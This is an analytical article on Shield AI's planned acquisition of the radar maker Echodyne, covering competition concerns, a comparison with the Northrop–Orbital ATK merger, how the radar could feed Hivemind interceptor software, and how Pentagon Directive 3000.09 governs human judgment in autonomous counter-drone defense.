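Shield AI would need outside buyers for nearly all of the 30,000 radar panels a year that Echodyne's new plant could make. Shield AI makes 200 V-BAT surveillance drones a year, and Sacra reports a planned rate of 150 X-BAT jets. One radar on each aircraft would take 350 panels, about 1% of the plant's capacity.

Refusing to sell radars to competitors would also cost Shield AI money now for an uncertain gain later. Suppose Echodyne makes a 40% profit on a $640,000 set of radars. Shield AI would then lose $256,000 in profit on each set it withheld from a competitor. If Shield AI sold its own complete counter-drone system and earned $1 million on each, refusing would pay only if more than about a quarter of the competitor's customers switched to Shield AI. The company doesn't appear to sell such a system, so for now those customers would buy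 one with another radar.

Echodyne customers that compete with Shield AI can choose other radars, including those of SRC and RADA. Anduril has its own, having bought the radar business of Numerica, a Colorado company, in 2025. Anduril could also retaliate, because the Pentagon chose its Lattice software as the common counter-drone software, and Echodyne needs its radars to work well with Lattice.

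These incentives could change if Shield AI began to sell complete systems, because it would then gain more from each customer that a competitor lost. Echodyne's low prices also make it harder to replace, even though other radars are available. A company that designed a $2 million system around $640,000 of radar could not easily switch to radar costing $2 million or more, the price that Frankenberg, Echodyne's chief executive, gives for some rivals' products.

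### What happened when Northrop bought a supplier of rocket motors

Regulators faced a similar problem in 2017, when Northrop Grumman agreed to buy Orbital ATK for $7.8 billion plus debt. Orbital ATK was one of two major American makers of the large solid-fuel motors that power missiles, and Northrop competed to build the missiles. The FTC feared that Northrop would withhold motors from its competitors, charge them more, or pass their secrets to its own missile team.

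The FTC allowed the purchase in June 2018 with conditions. Northrop had to offer the motors to competitors on nondiscriminatory terms and keep its missile team from seeing those competitors' confidential information. The Pentagon would appoint a compliance officer to check that Northrop met these terms.

A year later Boeing pulled out of the competition to build the Air Force's new nuclear missile. It complained that Northrop's control of the motors was an unfair advantage and that Northrop had taken months to agree on how to protect Boeing's information, leaving too little time to negotiate a competitive price. Northrop was the only remaining bidder and won a $13.3 billion contract in 2020, so the order did not keep two companies in the competition, even if Northrop followed it exactly.

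Echodyne's customers have more alternatives than Boeing had, so officials have less reason to demand conditions or go to court. If they do want conditions, Boeing's experience suggests setting deadlines for quotes and deliveries as well as requiring equal prices. The Northrop review took nearly nine months, and one that long would delay the Echodyne closing until late July 2027, well after Shield AI expects it.

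News reports of the agreement mention no promise that Echodyne will keep selling to all customers on equal terms, but Shield AI said in June that Aechelon would continue to serve its existing customers and government programs. A similar statement about Echodyne would reassure its customers a little, but it wouldn't set prices or delivery dates, and Shield AI could reverse it unless bound by a contract or an FTC order.

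### Echodyne's place in the company

Echodyne will join Shield AI's mission systems division. The purchase will expand that business into counter-drone sensing and related security work, according to *Shield agrees $5.3bn acquisition of radar maker Echodyne* (Singsit, 2026). Frankenberg will stay in charge of Echodyne and report to Shield AI's chief executive, Gary Steele. The companies plan no job cuts and won't require Echodyne's staff to move. These details come from AiSeek's machine-written summary of a Breaking Defense article, so they are less certain than the price.

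Frankenberg reports to Steele, which makes it harder to protect competitors' secrets. Shield AI could keep Echodyne's order book away from the teams that bid against Anduril, but Steele supervises both businesses. An effective barrier would have to limit what Frankenberg can tell Steele, perhaps to sales totals that don't identify customers or their plans.

It is easier to believe that the jobs will be kept, because Echodyne was already hiring for its new plant and Shield AI is buying the company partly for its ability to make radars. The greater risk is probably that engineers will quit, since many may receive a large payment at closing. Companies often pay part of this money only to employees who stay for a few years, but neither Shield AI nor Echodyne has described such terms.

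Shield AI's managers will also be busy with Aechelon, which the company bought only in June, and with preparing X-BAT for its first flight. Steele said in November that he expected further acquisitions, according to Sacra. Leaving Echodyne mostly alone would reduce disruption but make it harder to combine the radar with Hivemind.

### Steele's reasons for buying

Steele describes the company as three businesses: autonomy software, autonomous systems and mission systems. In the remarks that AiSeek relays, he says all three are growing quickly and have high profit margins. Neither company publishes the margins of its separate businesses, so outsiders can't check his claim about margins.

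The purchase also conflicts with Steele's goal of having the Hivemind software supply half of Shield AI's revenue by 2028, when he expected the total to reach $1 billion. If Echodyne added $500 million of radar sales, Hivemind's share would fall from half to a third. Investors who value Shield AI as a software company may care about the change even if total sales are much higher.

His other reason is that Echodyne's hardware is what he calls "dual-use," so Shield AI can also sell it outside the military. He told Bloomberg that "literally every single thing is going to need protection from drones," as Stanciuc reported. Echodyne already has commercial customers, and it says the Federal Communications Commission has authorized EchoShield, its larger radar, for non-experimental use. Without that authorization, the company couldn't sell the radar widely to American businesses.

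Police departments would buy many of the public-safety systems, so much of that market would still be sales to government. Since private owners can't legally disable drones, Steele's market beyond governments is mainly for detection, which suits Echodyne better than it would a maker of jammers.

Shield AI will meet a strong competitor there. In August 2026 Motorola Solutions (2026) bought D-Fend Solutions, a counter-drone company, for $1.5 billion to sell to police and operators of critical infrastructure. Motorola already supplies many police departments with radios, so its sales staff know the buyers. D-Fend's equipment takes control of a drone through its radio link, so it doesn't work on drones that send and receive no radio signals. A police department would need a radar to detect those drones too, so Motorola could become an Echodyne customer.

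### Following one drone from radar to interceptor

The technical case for the purchase is that Shield AI's software could use tracks from Echodyne's radar to send interceptors after drones. For example, if a small drone flew toward a base at 20 meters per second, EchoShield would detect it three kilometers away, link its echoes into a track and estimate the probability that it is a drone. Echodyne designed the radar to send this information to command software and to programs that combine data from several sensors (Echodyne, 2024).

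If tracking and classification take 10 seconds, the drone is 2.8 kilometers away when they finish. Software then turns a camera toward it. An operator looks at the picture, checks that no friendly drone should be there and approves an interception. If these steps take 20 seconds, the drone is 2.4 kilometers away when the interceptor takes off.

The interceptor flies at 60 meters per second, so the two approach each other at 80 meters per second. They meet after 30 seconds, 1.8 kilometers from the base. If the operator had needed another minute, they would have met 900 meters from the base. Better software can shorten some of these steps, but in this example the human decision takes longer than the radar's work.

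EchoShield's error of up to half a degree amounts to up to about 16 meters at a range of 1.8 kilometers. The radar can therefore guide the interceptor close to the drone, but a direct hit usually requires a sensor on the interceptor too. At 200 meters from the drone, a camera with a 30-degree view covers an area more than 100 meters wide, so the drone should be in view. Software on the interceptor would then steer it the rest of the way.

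Frankenberg makes a stronger claim for the radar in an Echodyne release about Trust Automation's Air Force systems. He says buyers now expect a radar to have "the precision to consistently direct kinetic effectors", meaning weapons that physically hit the drone. A copy of the release on SpaceWar describes using radar data to turn cameras and cue weapons, but neither version gives a hit rate.

Hivemind could help most when several drones attack at once. Suppose a base has two interceptors, and two drones, A and B, are approaching:

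| | Time to reach drone A | Time to reach drone B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interceptor 1 | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Interceptor 2 | 25 seconds | 60 seconds |

A hurried crew might send Interceptor 1 to drone A, because that is the quickest match. Interceptor 2 would then need 60 seconds to reach drone B. If the crew swapped the targets, both interceptions would be over in 30 seconds. A person can work this out for two drones, but 20 drones and 20 interceptors can be paired in more than two billion billion ways. Standard algorithms find the best pairing almost instantly and can repeat the calculation whenever a drone turns.

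### What the companies have shown so far

Other companies have already connected Echodyne's radars to their software. Picogrid sells a program called Legion that takes in data from Echodyne's EchoGuard radar and passes it to other systems in real time, including an Android map app that soldiers use (Picogrid, 2025). Picogrid says it has delivered the radar and software together at sites from the Pacific to Europe, including permanent operating locations. Trust Automation's three base-defense systems follow an open sensor standard, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. This should make it easier to connect or replace a radar.

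| Step | Who or what does it | What companies have shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect, track and classify | Radar software | Echodyne's customers already use it |
| Send the track to other equipment | Connecting software | Picogrid has done this at military sites |
| Approve the interception | Usually a person | Existing counter-drone systems already work this way |
| Match interceptors to drones | Possibly Hivemind | Hivemind has coordinated vehicles, but not publicly for this job |
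| Fly to the drone | Interceptor software, possibly Hivemind | No announced interception combines Hivemind with an Echodyne radar |

Shield AI's *Newsroom* (2026) suggests that the two companies' work was still separate last summer. It lists nine items for July, including a demonstration of several autonomous boats working together in Taiwan and an electronic warfare flight test with L3Harris, but none of the titles mentions Echodyne. The items are evidence that Hivemind can coordinate vehicles, which is useful for interception, but a boat on patrol has much more time to react than an interceptor closing at 80 meters per second.

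Picogrid's work also weakens the argument that Shield AI needs to own Echodyne. If Hivemind needs only finished tracks, Shield AI could buy radars and connect them as other companies do. A $5.3 billion acquisition should give it something that ordinary customers can't get.

One possibility is to let Hivemind influence where the radar points its beam. EchoShield can look in only so many directions each second. A drone flying at 20 meters per second moves 20 meters between updates if the radar updates its track once a second, but only two meters if it updates ten times a second. Hivemind could request more updates just before an interception, which would slow the radar's search elsewhere for a few seconds. Echodyne describes its radars as software-defined, so its engineers could probably add this without changing the antenna. But they could offer the same feature to other customers, and Shield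 AI's competitors would ask for it.

Raw radar recordings may be harder for other companies to get. Shield AI could use them to make Aechelon's simulated radar produce realistic birds, ground clutter and false tracks, then train Hivemind to handle them. That would address a weakness in simulated testing. But Shield AI has announced no results from such work, and it can't freely share Echodyne's technical data with its own engineers before closing.

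### Decisions that US policy leaves to people

Software can already do most of the steps between detection and interception. Pentagon policy mainly governs who selects the target. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

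Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets an operator has selected. In the example above, the operator chooses the drone and the interceptor flies itself there, so the system is semi-autonomous. If software selected the drone and launched the interceptor, the system would be an autonomous weapon. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before use.

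Many base defenses could qualify for an exception. A system doesn't need that extra approval if it protects an occupied base from sudden or overwhelming attacks, aims at objects rather than people, and has an operator who can stop it. The exception exists because these attacks can happen too fast for an operator to approve each interception. If 20 drones arrived within a minute, the operator would have three seconds per drone. Under the exception, the operator could let the software choose targets and step in when it made a mistake.

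Commanders would still decide when to turn the system on, which area it covers and what it may attack. These decisions are difficult because some drones near a base are friendly. The defenders of Tower 22 may have mistaken the drone that hit them for an American one. Software could make the opposite mistake and shoot down an American drone, and an operator supervising 20 interceptors might not notice in time to stop it.

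International rules may eventually affect these choices. Governments at the UN have long disagreed about binding limits on autonomous weapons, but in November 2026 they decided to begin drafting rules.

Directive 3000.09 applies to the military, not to the police forces that Steele hopes to supply. A falling drone could injure people in a crowded stadium, so a system that launches interceptors by itself would be much harder to justify there than at a remote base.
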